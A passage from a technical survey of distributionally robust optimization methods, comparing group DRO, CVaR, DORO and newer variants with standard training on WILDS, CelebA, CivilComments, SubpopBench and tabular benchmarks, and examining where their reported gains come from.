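| GlobalWheat | 63.3 | 51.2 (1.8) | 47.9 (2.0) | −3.3 | 1.6 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 (3.6) | 70.0 (2.0) | +14.0 | 1.8 |
| FMoW | 48.6 | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.8) | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| PovertyMap | 0.60 | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | −0.06 | 0.04 |
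| Amazon | 71.9 | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Py150 | 75.4 | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | −2.0 | 0.1 |

Group DRO scores lower on nine of the ten datasets. The deficits on iWildCam, RxRx1, OGB-MolPCBA and Py150 are far too large to be chance. The deficit on GlobalWheat is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with only three runs per method. The differences on FMoW and Amazon could easily be noise.

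Camelyon17 is the least informative dataset. Even with ten runs per method, the standard error is 3.1 points, so a real advantage of four or five points for either method could go undetected. The variation appears mainly at the test hospital, which Koh and colleagues chose because its slides looked the most distinctive. ERM runs with nearly equal accuracy at the validation hospital differed widely at the test hospital, so validation accuracy could not be used to pick out the good ones. Moving a single slide from the test hospital into the training set raised ERM's accuracy on the remaining slides from 71.0% to 82.9%, a much larger effect than that of any training objective in the comparison.

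PovertyMap's standard deviations also reflect differences between the five divisions of the countries, some of which are harder than others for any method. The standard error in the table therefore probably overstates the uncertainty. Group DRO's deficit is real if it scored about 0.06 lower in each division, but the published averages don't show whether it did.

### CivilComments: where the gain came from

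CivilComments contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and a majority vote decided whether it was toxic and which identities it mentioned. The benchmark uses eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A classifier can learn to associate mentions of an identity with toxicity and then flag harmless comments that mention it.

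The comments that mention each identity are split into a toxic and a non-toxic group, for a total of 16 groups. Without this split, two identities could have equal accuracy even if the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments about one and missed abuse of the other. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and comments that mention none belong to no group. The smallest group in the test set has 520 comments, so the worst-group score is based on more data here than in CelebA, where the smallest test group has 180 portraits.

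ERM reached 92.2% accuracy on average but 56.0% in its worst group. It was less accurate on toxic comments, a minority of the data. For example, it classified correctly only 57.4% of those that mention other religions.

Koh and colleagues also ran several methods that the main comparison leaves out:

| Method | Groups in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 92.2 | 56.0 (3.6) |
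| Equal sampling | Toxic, non-toxic | 89.8 | 69.2 (0.9) |
| Group DRO | Toxic, non-toxic | 90.2 | 69.1 (1.8) |
| Equal sampling | Toxicity × Black identity | 89.2 | 66.2 (1.2) |
| CORAL | Toxicity × Black identity | 88.7 | 65.6 (1.3) |
| IRM | Toxicity × Black identity | 88.8 | 66.3 (2.1) |
| Group DRO | Toxicity × Black identity | 89.9 | 70.0 (2.0) |

On CivilComments, group DRO scores 14.0 points higher than ERM. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often gives 13.2 of those points, without identity labels in training or a worst-case objective. The remaining 0.8 points are less than their standard error of 1.0. Most of group DRO's gain on this dataset therefore comes from correcting for the rarity of toxic comments.

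The worst-case objective did help when both methods used the same four groups. Group DRO beat equal sampling by 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.0. One plausible reason is that equal sampling takes half of its draws from comments that mention Black identity, which make up under 4% of the training data. Group DRO can reduce the weight of those comments once their loss is no longer the highest. Idrissi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for group DRO's advantage on MultiNLI.

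Koh and colleagues chose these four groups after training group DRO with only the two classes as its groups. That model correctly classified only 72.2% of the harmless comments that mention Black identity, the lowest figure for any identity. Adding that identity to the training groups slightly improved accuracy on comments that mention it but lowered accuracy in other groups, including harmless comments about LGBTQ people. A version with 512 groups, one for every combination of toxicity and the eight identities, did about as well as the versions with two or four.

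Changing the weight of the toxic class cannot fix all the remaining errors. Among comments that mention Christians, the two-class group DRO model correctly classified 69.2% of the toxic ones and 92.6% of the non-toxic ones. For comments that mention Black identity, the figures were 79.6% and 72.2%. More weight on toxic comments would help the model catch those that mention Christians, but it would also make the model flag more non-toxic comments that mention Black identity. The highest achievable worst-group accuracy is also unknown, because crowdworkers may disagree more about comments on some identities than on others.

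CORAL and IRM are methods for domain generalization. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. IRM penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. On CivilComments, their large gains over ERM came entirely from upsampling the rare groups, and the penalties added nothing measurable. CORAL scored 65.6% and IRM 66.3% with implementations that, unlike ERM's, draw equally from every training group. Equal sampling from the same groups without either penalty scored 66.2%.

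### Why the other worst-group datasets showed no gain

FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon also measure performance on the worst group or a low percentile, which might favor a method designed for the worst group. In FMoW and PovertyMap, however, the groups used for training differed from the groups used for scoring.

For FMoW, group DRO treated years as groups, so it minimized the loss on the worst training year. The score depends on the worst region, Africa. The figures below are accuracies by region.

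| Region | ERM, images before 2013 | ERM, images from 2016 on | Group DRO, images from 2016 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | 55.1 |
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | 54.6 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | 58.5 |

Using the regions as groups might not have helped either. On new locations from the training years, ERM's accuracy in Africa was 69.1%, more than 10 points above Europe's. If the training losses followed the same pattern, group DRO over regions would have shifted weight toward Europe and Asia. Africa became the worst region only in the later images, and nothing in the training data indicated that it would.

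A shortage of African images only partly explains the collapse in accuracy there, since Oceania also has few images and its accuracy does not collapse. Africa's mix of land uses differs sharply from that of other regions, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities, and Koh and colleagues suggest that the continent may also have changed more over the period. When half of the training images came from 2013 or later, with the total unchanged, worst-region accuracy rose from 32.3% to 48.6%.

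PovertyMap has a similar mismatch. Group DRO minimized the squared error in the worst training country, while the score is a correlation within urban or rural areas of new countries. These goals can conflict. A country whose wealth is hard to estimate from satellite images may keep a high squared error and therefore most of the weight, even if that does little to improve predictions for rural villages elsewhere. Visual clues may also mean different things in different countries. Metal roofs distinguish richer from poorer households in Kenya and Uganda but might indicate poverty in another country. When ERM was trained on the same number of images drawn from all the countries, its rural correlation in the test countries rose from 0.46 to 0.60, so the official training set lacked important information.

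The Amazon result is more surprising because the training groups and the scored groups are both reviewers. The test reviewers are all new, so group DRO has no guarantee for them. But even on held-out reviews by people in the training set, accuracy at the 10th percentile was lower with group DRO (55.8%) than with ERM (57.3%).

Part of the gap between reviewers is due to chance, because each test reviewer has only 75 reviews. If ERM's true accuracy were 71.9% (its average) for every reviewer, its accuracy at the 10th percentile would still be only 65.4%. The actual figure is 53.8%, so real differences exist, but chance alone would produce about a third of the 18-point gap between the average and the 10th percentile. Some reviewers may also write text that is a poor guide to the number of stars they gave. Their losses would stay high under any model, and group DRO would put its weight on them.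 Koh and colleagues suggest that methods for this dataset may need to handle many groups at once or adapt their predictions to each user.

Unlike all three, CivilComments has a rare class that was present in training, that the model could learn, and that is the same in the test comments.

### Where group DRO did clearly worse

In iWildCam, group DRO's macro F1 was 7.1 points below ERM's, but its average accuracy was within noise of ERM's (72.7% for group DRO and 71.6% for ERM), so the loss evidently fell on rare species. Group DRO balanced the training over cameras, which may not give a rare species more weight, because the species can be rare at every camera where it appears. The number of photos per camera also ranges from 1 to 8,494 in the full dataset, so sampling cameras equally means repeating the same few photos from some cameras many times. Giving every species equal weight also produced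 a lower macro F1 than ERM, at 26.2.

The batches in RxRx1 cover four types of human cell, with the most common type making up 16 of the 33 training batches and the rarest only three. All methods are less accurate on the rarest type, so an objective that concentrates on the worst batch is likely to favor a cell type that contributes little to the average test score. Group DRO was less accurate than ERM even on held-out images from the training batches (28.1% compared with 35.9%), so its lower accuracy on new batches can't be due entirely to features that helped on the worst training batches but failed to transfer.

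The OGB-MolPCBA training set has almost 45,000 scaffolds, with an average of 7.8 molecules each. Group DRO estimates a loss for each group, and so few molecules give a poor estimate. Koh and colleagues identify underfitting as the main problem for the methods that use scaffolds. They report training scores of 20.0 for CORAL and 15.9 for IRM, compared with 36.1 for ERM, but give no training score for group DRO.

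The shift gap is misleading on Py150. ERM's accuracy on class and method names fell from 75.4% in familiar repositories to 67.9% in new ones, a gap of 7.5 points. Group DRO's fell from 70.8% to 65.9%, a smaller gap of 4.9 points, but a programmer would get better suggestions from ERM in both kinds of repository.

### The same comparison on DomainBed

These results agree with earlier ones from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's suite of seven image datasets for testing domain generalization. Each run holds out one domain, such as cartoons or sketches, and trains on the others. With equal tuning for every method, ERM averaged 67.0% and group DRO 65.5% when models were selected using data from the training domains. The averages were 63.8% and 61.8% when whole training domains took turns as validation data, and 68.9% and 68.4% under the oracle rule. DomainNet, the largest dataset, accounts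 for three quarters of the first gap, with 41.2% for ERM and 33.7% for group DRO. On the other six datasets, the two methods' averages were within half a point of each other. Later figures from the DomainBed repository, reprinted without DomainNet in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), are similar, at 70.9% for ERM and 70.1% for group DRO. The choice of domains may be part of the problem. *Automated Domain Discovery from Multiple Sources to Improve Zero-Shot Generalization* (2021) also found that group DRO often did worse than ERM with the given domains, but a version that first sorted the training examples into new domains did significantly better than ERM.

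### Better pre-training and augmentation

The WILDS baselines were modest by design, and some used no data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of pre-trained network and augmentation matters. They trained 1,330 models on Waterbirds, three WILDS datasets and DomainNet, starting from seven pre-trained networks. Unlike Koh and colleagues, they tuned hyperparameters separately in each setting, which makes the comparison fairer to group DRO.

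Their ERM runs include two stronger forms of augmentation. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. GroupMix, a variant of Mixup, also gives more weight to examples from small groups, so it uses group labels even though Liu and colleagues count it as ERM. In the table, "average" is the mean over the seven starting networks, and the ERM average is for ordinary augmentation. The metrics are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and FMoW, macro F1 for iWildCam and average accuracy for the other two.

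| Dataset | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, best | Group DRO, best | Best of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.5 | 88.0 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| FMoW | 36.6 | 36.9 | 40.2 | 39.0 | 40.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| iWildCam | 35.4 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 24.0 | 43.2 |
| DomainNet | 45.8 | 37.8 | 49.8 | 43.1 | 52.1 |

The best ERM runs nearly match the best runs overall on the first three datasets and come within 2.3 points on the other two. CORAL produced the best result on every dataset except Waterbirds. These differences are small compared with the effect of the training recipe. On Camelyon17, Liu and colleagues list 70.8% for plain ERM with the benchmark's default network, 82.0% with ordinary augmentation and 91.8% with mixup. Mixup also reduced the standard deviation between runs from 7.2 points to 0.7, so much of the noise that makes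 the original Camelyon17 comparison hard to interpret was avoidable.

Group DRO remained useful on Waterbirds, where it had the best worst-group accuracy with six of the seven starting networks. ERM matched it only when trained with a form of GroupMix. With ordinary augmentation, ERM's best result was 88.5%, even with equal sampling from every group.

On iWildCam, group DRO fell further behind ERM with better networks. It trailed ERM with all seven networks, by an average of 17 points, compared with 7 in the original benchmark. Group DRO had its own hyperparameter search this time, so ERM's tuning advantage in WILDS is unlikely to explain the original result.

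Liu and colleagues conclude that group DRO suits small datasets. This is doubtful, because Camelyon17 has 302,436 training images, more than twice as many as iWildCam. The number of classes, which they also mention, fits the results better. Waterbirds and Camelyon17 have two classes each, while iWildCam has 182. With many classes, balancing over domains may leave the rare ones unprotected. But the methods perform almost the same on FMoW, which has 62 classes, and this suggests that the number of classes doesn't fully explain the results.

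Liu and colleagues describe FMoW's groups as the five regions, not years, and count 1,582 training images from Africa and 34,816 from Europe. Despite this imbalance, group DRO's average was only 0.3 points above ERM's with ordinary augmentation. Such a small gain from grouping by region would be expected if Africa is difficult mainly in the later images.

### The public leaderboard

The Stanford AI Lab set up a public leaderboard to track progress on robust learning, and researchers can submit new results to it. Its rules address some of the problems above by requiring ten runs instead of three for Camelyon17 and by providing a separate track for methods that use color augmentation or networks pre-trained on other data. The separate track keeps the effects of these techniques from being confused with those of better training objectives.

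In May 2022, the best published single-model results that Liu and colleagues found on this leaderboard and a similar site included 93.3% on Camelyon17, from model-based domain generalization, and 35.5% for FMoW's worst region, from selective augmentation. The best result on Waterbirds was still the 91.4% from the original group DRO paper. By then, version 2.0 of WILDS had added unlabelled examples to eight of the datasets. According to the WILDS home page, the labelled data and metrics did not change, so newer methods can be compared directly with the 2021 results for ERM and group DRO.

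## DRO with other uncertainty sets

Group DRO requires a group label on every training example, and its guarantee covers only changes in the proportions of those groups. Researchers have tried to overcome both limits by changing the uncertainty set. CVaR and chi-square DRO train without group labels, while two methods from 2025 aim to protect against other kinds of shift as well. On the standard image and text datasets, CVaR DRO scores well below group DRO, and the 2025 methods typically score zero to five points above group DRO. The gain was larger, at 12 points, on an altered version of CelebA in which the blond men wear glasses in the test set but not in the training set.

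### CVaR and chi-square DRO on three datasets

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) compared ERM with CVaR and chi-square DRO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. COMPAS is a table of criminal records with 5,049 training examples, and the task is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. Its four overlapping groups are white people, people of other races, men and women. CivilComments has the same 16 groups as in WILDS. For CelebA, Zhai and colleagues built 16 overlapping groups the same way, by crossing eight traits, such as "young" and "wavy hair", with the two hair colors. Blond men are still the smallest group.

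The table shows accuracies, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. They come from five runs on CivilComments and ten on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, CVaR | Average, chi-square | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, CVaR | Worst group, chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 68.8 (0.2) | 68.2 (0.3) | 67.3 (0.6) |
| CelebA | 95.0 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 53.9 (2.0) | 66.4 (2.3) | 67.8 (3.2) |
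| CivilComments | 92.0 | 89.1 | 90.1 | 64.6 (2.5) | 63.9 (4.4) | 65.6 (1.5) |

On CelebA, both robust objectives gain more than 12 points in the worst group but lose more than 11 on average. On CivilComments, their worst-group results are within noise of ERM's, and on COMPAS, both objectives do worse than ERM on both measures.

Zhai and colleagues tuned ERM less than CVaR and chi-square DRO. They used one learning rate and one weight decay per dataset for all methods, then searched over $\alpha$, the smallest group share to protect, for the two DRO methods. Every method could use the epoch with its highest worst-group validation accuracy. The ERM baseline on CelebA is therefore weak. Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM over 50 hyperparameter combinations and reached 79.7% on CelebA, although they used a different network and only the original four groups.

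CVaR did best on CelebA at $\alpha=0.1$, where its guarantee covers only groups with at least a tenth of the training data. Blond men make up 0.85%, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The results were also sensitive to $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.2$, CVaR's worst-group accuracy was 49.9%, below ERM's. Chi-square DRO did best at about the same level of protection as CVaR, although its best $\alpha$ was 0.25. The two values differ mostly because of notation. Zhai and colleagues set the chi-square radius to $\rho=\frac12(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is 4.5 at $\alpha=0.25$, and this is the smallest radius at which the uncertainty set includes every group with at least a tenth of the data.

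### Why outliers harm these objectives

CVaR and chi-square DRO weight examples by their losses alone. A high loss can come from a rare group or from an outlier, which is an example unlike most of the data, such as a portrait with the wrong hair color recorded. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong and the model fits everything else well. With $\alpha=0.1$, CVaR gives each example in the worst tenth ten times its ordinary weight, so the mislabeled examples receive 10% of the total weight, and the model can lower their loss only by learning the wrong labels.

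On COMPAS the problem is much bigger, because ERM misclassifies about 31% of people. With two classes and the usual logarithmic loss, every misclassified example has a higher loss than every correctly classified one. The best $\alpha$ on COMPAS was 0.5, so the misclassified people would receive about three fifths of CVaR's weight.

Zhai and colleagues tested this explanation by removing examples from the COMPAS training set. They trained a model with ERM and deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss. They did this for five rounds, each with a fresh model, and removed 20% of the data in total. On the original data, the accuracy of both DRO methods had fluctuated between epochs and stayed below ERM's, even though their training losses fell steadily. On the reduced data, both were stable and did better than ERM. Zhai and colleagues then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. ERM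 lost a little accuracy, while both DRO methods lost a lot and became unstable again.

The 1,000 examples in the deletion test may not have been errors. Some people reoffend when their records suggest they won't, and a model will have a high loss on them even if every label is correct. The label-flipping test is stronger because the added labels are known to be wrong. Together, the tests show that DRO performs worse when the data contain many examples that the model cannot predict, whatever the reason. Koh and colleagues found the same problem in their police-stop data, where reweighting could not fix noisy labels.

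### Discarding the highest losses first

DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization) assumes that the training distribution is a mixture $(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon\tilde P$, where $P$ is the clean distribution and $\tilde P$ can be anything. It discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses and takes the worst case over the rest. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the loss of every example in the batch and sort the losses.
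2. Drop the highest fraction $\epsilon$.
3. Apply the CVaR or chi-square weights to the remaining examples.
4. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss.

For CVaR on CelebA, the best settings were $\epsilon=0.005$ and $\alpha=0.2$, with batches of 400 images. Each step ignored the two images with the highest losses and trained on the roughly 80 with the next-highest losses. An image ignored in one step could still be used in a later one.

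The dropped examples may belong to the group that needs protection. A batch of 400 CelebA portraits contains only three or four blond men on average, so dropping two portraits could remove half of the blond men. This may be why, with $\alpha=0.2$, worst-group accuracy peaked at $\epsilon=0.005$ for both objectives and fell at larger values.

| Dataset | Objective | Average accuracy with DORO | Worst-group accuracy with DORO | Change from the same objective without DORO | Difference from ERM |
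|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | CVaR | 69.4 | 69.1 (0.1) | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| COMPAS | Chi-square | 69.6 | 69.2 (0.1) | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| CelebA | CVaR | 92.9 | 72.2 (3.1) | +5.7 | +18.2 |
| CelebA | Chi-square | 82.2 | 68.3 (1.8) | +0.6 | +14.4 |
| CivilComments | CVaR | 90.5 | 68.0 (2.1) | +4.1 | +3.4 |
| CivilComments | Chi-square | 90.1 | 67.2 (2.5) | +1.6 | +2.6 |

The last two columns show worst-group accuracy. DORO helped most with CVaR on CelebA, where it also restored 10 of the 12 points of average accuracy that CVaR had lost. With chi-square DRO on CelebA, the worst-group gain was well within noise and average accuracy fell by 1.7 points, although the paper reports consistent improvement on both measures. The gains over ERM on COMPAS are under half a point, and they are doubtful because Zhai and colleagues split COMPAS only in two and apparently used the same 30% of the data to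 select and test models.

On CivilComments, the simpler method of sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often does about as well. It reached 69.2% in WILDS, with a smaller language model and no identity labels in training.

DORO also made training steadier. The table shows the standard deviation, in points, of test accuracy on CelebA across epochs within a run.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
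|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| CVaR with DORO | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Chi-square | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 1.6 | 13.0 |

Even with DORO, worst-group accuracy varied far more than under ERM. This makes the main results harder to interpret, because selecting the best of 30 epochs raises reported accuracy more for a method whose accuracy varies widely.

Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss on clean data is at most the larger of three times the DORO objective and $\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}$, where $\alpha$ is the true share of the smallest group and $\sigma$ bounds the root-mean-square loss. For blond men in CelebA, who make up 0.85% of the data, the second quantity is about $25\sigma$ when $\epsilon=0.005$. But the average loss of a group that size cannot exceed $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about $11\sigma$, under any training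 method, so the theorem guarantees nothing for that group.

### Choosing a model without group labels

These methods are meant for data without group labels, yet all the results above rely on group labels in the validation set. Zhai and colleagues also tried three selection rules on CelebA that need no group labels: the highest average accuracy, the lowest CVaR loss, and the lowest CVaR loss after discarding outliers. ERM had the highest worst-group accuracy under all three. With selection by average accuracy, ERM reached 45.8%, CVaR 39.3% and chi-square DRO 20.7%. DORO raised CVaR to 45.4%, but chi-square DRO only to 22.1%.

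Picking the model with the highest accuracy on the worst tenth of the validation examples nearly always gives the same choice as picking by average accuracy. If a model misclassifies 4% of all examples, those errors all fall in the worst tenth, where its accuracy is 60%. A model that misclassifies 5% has an accuracy of 50% there. Average accuracy ranks the two models the same way, and neither measure shows whether the errors are concentrated in one group.

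In *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) still describes this kind of model selection as an open problem and questions whether the many DRO methods of the past decade generalize better under shift. Other researchers have since tested DORO on tables of demographic data, and the next section covers those tests.

### Letting the distribution inside a group change

Group DRO treats each group's training distribution as correct, even when a group has only 56 examples. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, add a second level of uncertainty, so that each group's own distribution can also move:

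$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_gQ_g\ :\ q_g\ge0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g=1,\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\epsilon_g\Big\}.$$

$W_\infty$ is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another. The constraint lets every example in group $g$ move by at most $\epsilon_g$ without changing its label. The distance is between features, the numbers a network computes just before its last layer. A chi-square set could only reweight the 56 waterbirds on land, but this set also includes birds whose features differ slightly from theirs.

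The radius is $\epsilon_g=\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's number of training examples and $\epsilon$ is a constant to tune. On Waterbirds, the smallest group's radius is about eight times the largest group's. Training then minimizes

$$\max_q\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\lVert z'-z(x)\rVert\le\epsilon_g}\ell(z',y)\Big],$$

where $z(x)$ is the feature vector of input $x$ and $\ell(z',y)$ is the loss when the last layer receives $z'$ instead. For each example, the algorithm moves the features one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls them back if they leave the allowed radius. It then updates the group weights and the model as in group DRO. The objective is slightly too cautious, since some of the moved features may correspond to no real image.

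With two classes and a linear last layer, the worst movement reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the other's by $\epsilon_g$ times the length of a fixed weight vector. The model must therefore classify small groups by a wider margin. The group-size adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, but it changes only how much weight a group receives.

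Jo and colleagues tested the method on the original datasets and on altered versions of them. In the altered Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls, in testing. In the altered CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in training and all wear glasses in testing. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with standard deviations across runs in parentheses.

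| Dataset | Version | Group DRO | Hierarchical set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Original | 90.6 (0.2) | 90.8 (0.2) |
| Waterbirds | Original with corrected labels | 94.1 (0.6) | 95.1 (0.4) |
| Waterbirds | Altered, with corrected labels | 91.7 (0.3) | 93.7 (0.2) |
| CelebA | Original | 89.3 (1.3) | 90.4 (0.3) |
| CelebA | Altered | 59.8 (3.2) | 72.1 (2.0) |

The hierarchical uncertainty set adds little on the original datasets. On Waterbirds, correcting the labels matters more, because the original dataset labels three landbird species, including the western meadowlark, as waterbirds. Correcting these labels raised group DRO's score by 3.5 points, so label errors explain part of the method's apparent limitation.

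The gain on altered CelebA is large compared with the variation between runs. Group DRO lost almost 30 points when the test portraits changed, and the hierarchical set lost 18. But few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the test group is probably small, and the standard deviations across runs don't include the resulting sampling error. Three other methods that use group labels scored between 50% and 61%.

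Jo and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the L2 penalty and the group-size constant $C$, and selected models by worst-group validation accuracy. For their own method, they also tried eight values of $\epsilon$. On the altered datasets, they chose $\epsilon$ by arranging each group's training examples along a line by similarity, holding out one end at a time to imitate a shift within the group, and measuring accuracy on the smallest group. The paper describes no such step for group DRO, which has no $\epsilon$ to choose. The extra tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since raising $\epsilon$ above zero also helped on both altered datasets when the learning rate and L2 penalty were fixed.

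ERM did not have the same budget. Its scores on the original datasets, 62.6% and 47.7%, come from earlier papers, and Jo and colleagues did not run it on the altered ones. They ran a Wasserstein version of DRO without groups, which allowed every example the same movement. It scored well below the hierarchical set at every radius they tried, so the group weights are still needed. Jo and colleagues designed both the method and the altered datasets, whose shifts are the kind the method is built to handle.

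### A prediction head for each environment

Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, change the network as well as the objective. All environments (their word for groups or domains) share one feature extractor, but each has its own head, the last layer that turns features into a prediction. Write $L_{ij}$ for the loss of head $i$ on data from environment $j$. Training minimizes

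$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}L_{ii}(\theta)+\gamma\max_{i,j}L_{ij}(\theta).$$

The first term trains each head to perform well in its own environment. The second penalizes the worst of all $m^2$ pairings of a head with an environment (16 for four groups), such as the head for land backgrounds applied to birds on water. As in group DRO, the algorithm keeps a weight for each pairing and raises it exponentially with the pairing's loss.

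The environment of a test input is unknown, so the simplest version averages the scores of all the heads. If the heads are linear, this is equivalent to using a single head with averaged weights, so the final model is no more complex than one from group DRO. A second version trains a small gating network on validation data with environment labels to weight the heads for each input.

Jeong and colleagues attribute the method's gains mainly to the larger uncertainty set, but the objective suggests another explanation. If the second term were the whole objective, the extra pairings would give no protection beyond group DRO, because no head can have a worst-environment loss below group DRO's optimum, and giving every head the group DRO solution achieves that optimum. Any advantage therefore has to come from the first term, which counts all environments equally and lets the heads specialize.

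A further experiment on Waterbirds fits this explanation. When Jeong and colleagues penalized differences between the heads, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.9%, about the same as group DRO's 84.1%. The evidence is not strong, because the difference between the unpenalized method and group DRO is about 1.6 times its standard error.

### Results on subpopulation shifts

In their first comparison, Jeong and colleagues used the strong L2 penalties from the original group DRO experiments. Multi-expert DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% on CelebA and 86.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 85.7% and 84.1% for group DRO. They chose $\gamma=0.5$ by trying a range of values on these same two datasets, while group DRO kept its original settings. ERM's scores of 39.2% and 23.5% are not a fair baseline, because a strong penalty greatly lowers its worst-group accuracy.

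The second comparison is fairer to ERM. It uses eight datasets from SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark suite, which tests every method with 16 random hyperparameter settings. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The column for group DRO with several heads is a control in which the heads differ only in their random starting weights.

| Dataset | Task | ERM | CVaR DRO | Group DRO | Group DRO, several heads | Multi-expert DRO |
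|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type | 69.1 | 75.5 | 78.6 | 81.1 | 83.8 |
| CelebA | Hair color | 62.6 | 64.1 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 90.4 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | 63.7 | 68.7 | 70.6 | 71.5 | 73.4 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 66.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 | 74.8 | 75.7 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | 82.6 | 84.6 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| NICO++ | 60 kinds of object | 37.6 | 36.7 | 37.8 | 36.7 | 39.1 |
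| CheXpert | Disease in chest X-rays | 50.2 | 57.9 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 75.0 |
| Living17 | 17 kinds of animal | 28.2 | 28.3 | 27.2 | 28.8 | 32.6 |
| Average | | 57.6 | 59.9 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 69.5 |

CVaR DRO closes less than a quarter of the gap between ERM and group DRO, even though its model selection used group labels. On CelebA it gains only 1.5 points over ERM, compared with 12.5 points in Zhai and colleagues' experiments.

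Multi-expert DRO beats group DRO by 2.1 points on average. Nearly two thirds of that gain comes from Waterbirds and Living17, and it does no better on MultiNLI. The control, which averaged several heads, gained only 0.4 points, so averaging explains little of the improvement. The gating network raised the average to 70.0%, but it also learned from labelled validation data. Simpler methods come close, with equal reweighting of every group averaging 68.7% and LISA, which trains on blends of selected pairs of examples, averaging 69.3%. The paper is inconsistent about how the final models were chosen, mentioning test accuracy in one place and validation accuracy in another.

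### Results on new domains and mixed shifts

Jeong and colleagues also ran multi-expert DRO on three WILDS datasets and took the other methods' scores from earlier work. Standard deviations are in parentheses.

| Dataset | Metric | ERM | Group DRO | Multi-expert DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 84.2 (2.1) | 68.4 (7.3) | 87.8 (1.9) |
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | 31.5 (0.8) |
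| PovertyMap | Worst-group correlation | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | 0.49 (0.03) |

Multi-expert DRO's 19-point lead over group DRO on Camelyon17 is mostly due to pre-training. Multi-expert DRO started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while the group DRO score comes from a network without pre-training. The same pre-training improves ERM from 70.8% to 84.2%, which is 3.6 points below multi-expert DRO. That gap is about four times its standard error over ten runs.

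The iWildCam comparison has a similar problem because Jeong and colleagues used data augmentation for their method and lowered the step size for its weights. Their method still only matched the published ERM score. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ERM with ordinary augmentation averaged 35.4 across seven pre-trained networks.

On PovertyMap, multi-expert DRO achieves a higher correlation than ERM, by 0.04 in the worst group and by 0.02 on average (0.80 compared with 0.78). These differences could be due to chance, because the standard deviations across the five splits of the countries are 0.03 to 0.06.

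## Demographic groups in tabular data and patient records

The groups of concern in worst-group performance are often defined by age, sex and race. Tables of personal data usually record these attributes, so the labels that group DRO requires are usually available. But in two large comparisons from 2022, one mostly on survey and administrative data and the other on hospital records, group DRO rarely outperformed tuned standard training on the worst group and sometimes did worse.

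### Seventeen methods on eight tables

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, trained more than 340,000 model configurations. They used two binary attributes from each dataset to define four non-overlapping groups.

| Dataset | Rows | Prediction | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 499,350 | Income above $56,000 | Race, sex |
| ACS Public Coverage | 341,487 | Has public health insurance | Race, sex |
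| BRFSS | 175,745 | Has diabetes | Race, sex |
| LARC | 169,032 | University grade above the course median | Minority status, sex |
| Adult | 48,845 | Income above $50,000 | Race, sex |
| COMPAS | 7,215 | Reoffends within two years | Race, sex |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Community has a high rate of violent crime | Race, income level |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Credit risk | Age, sex |

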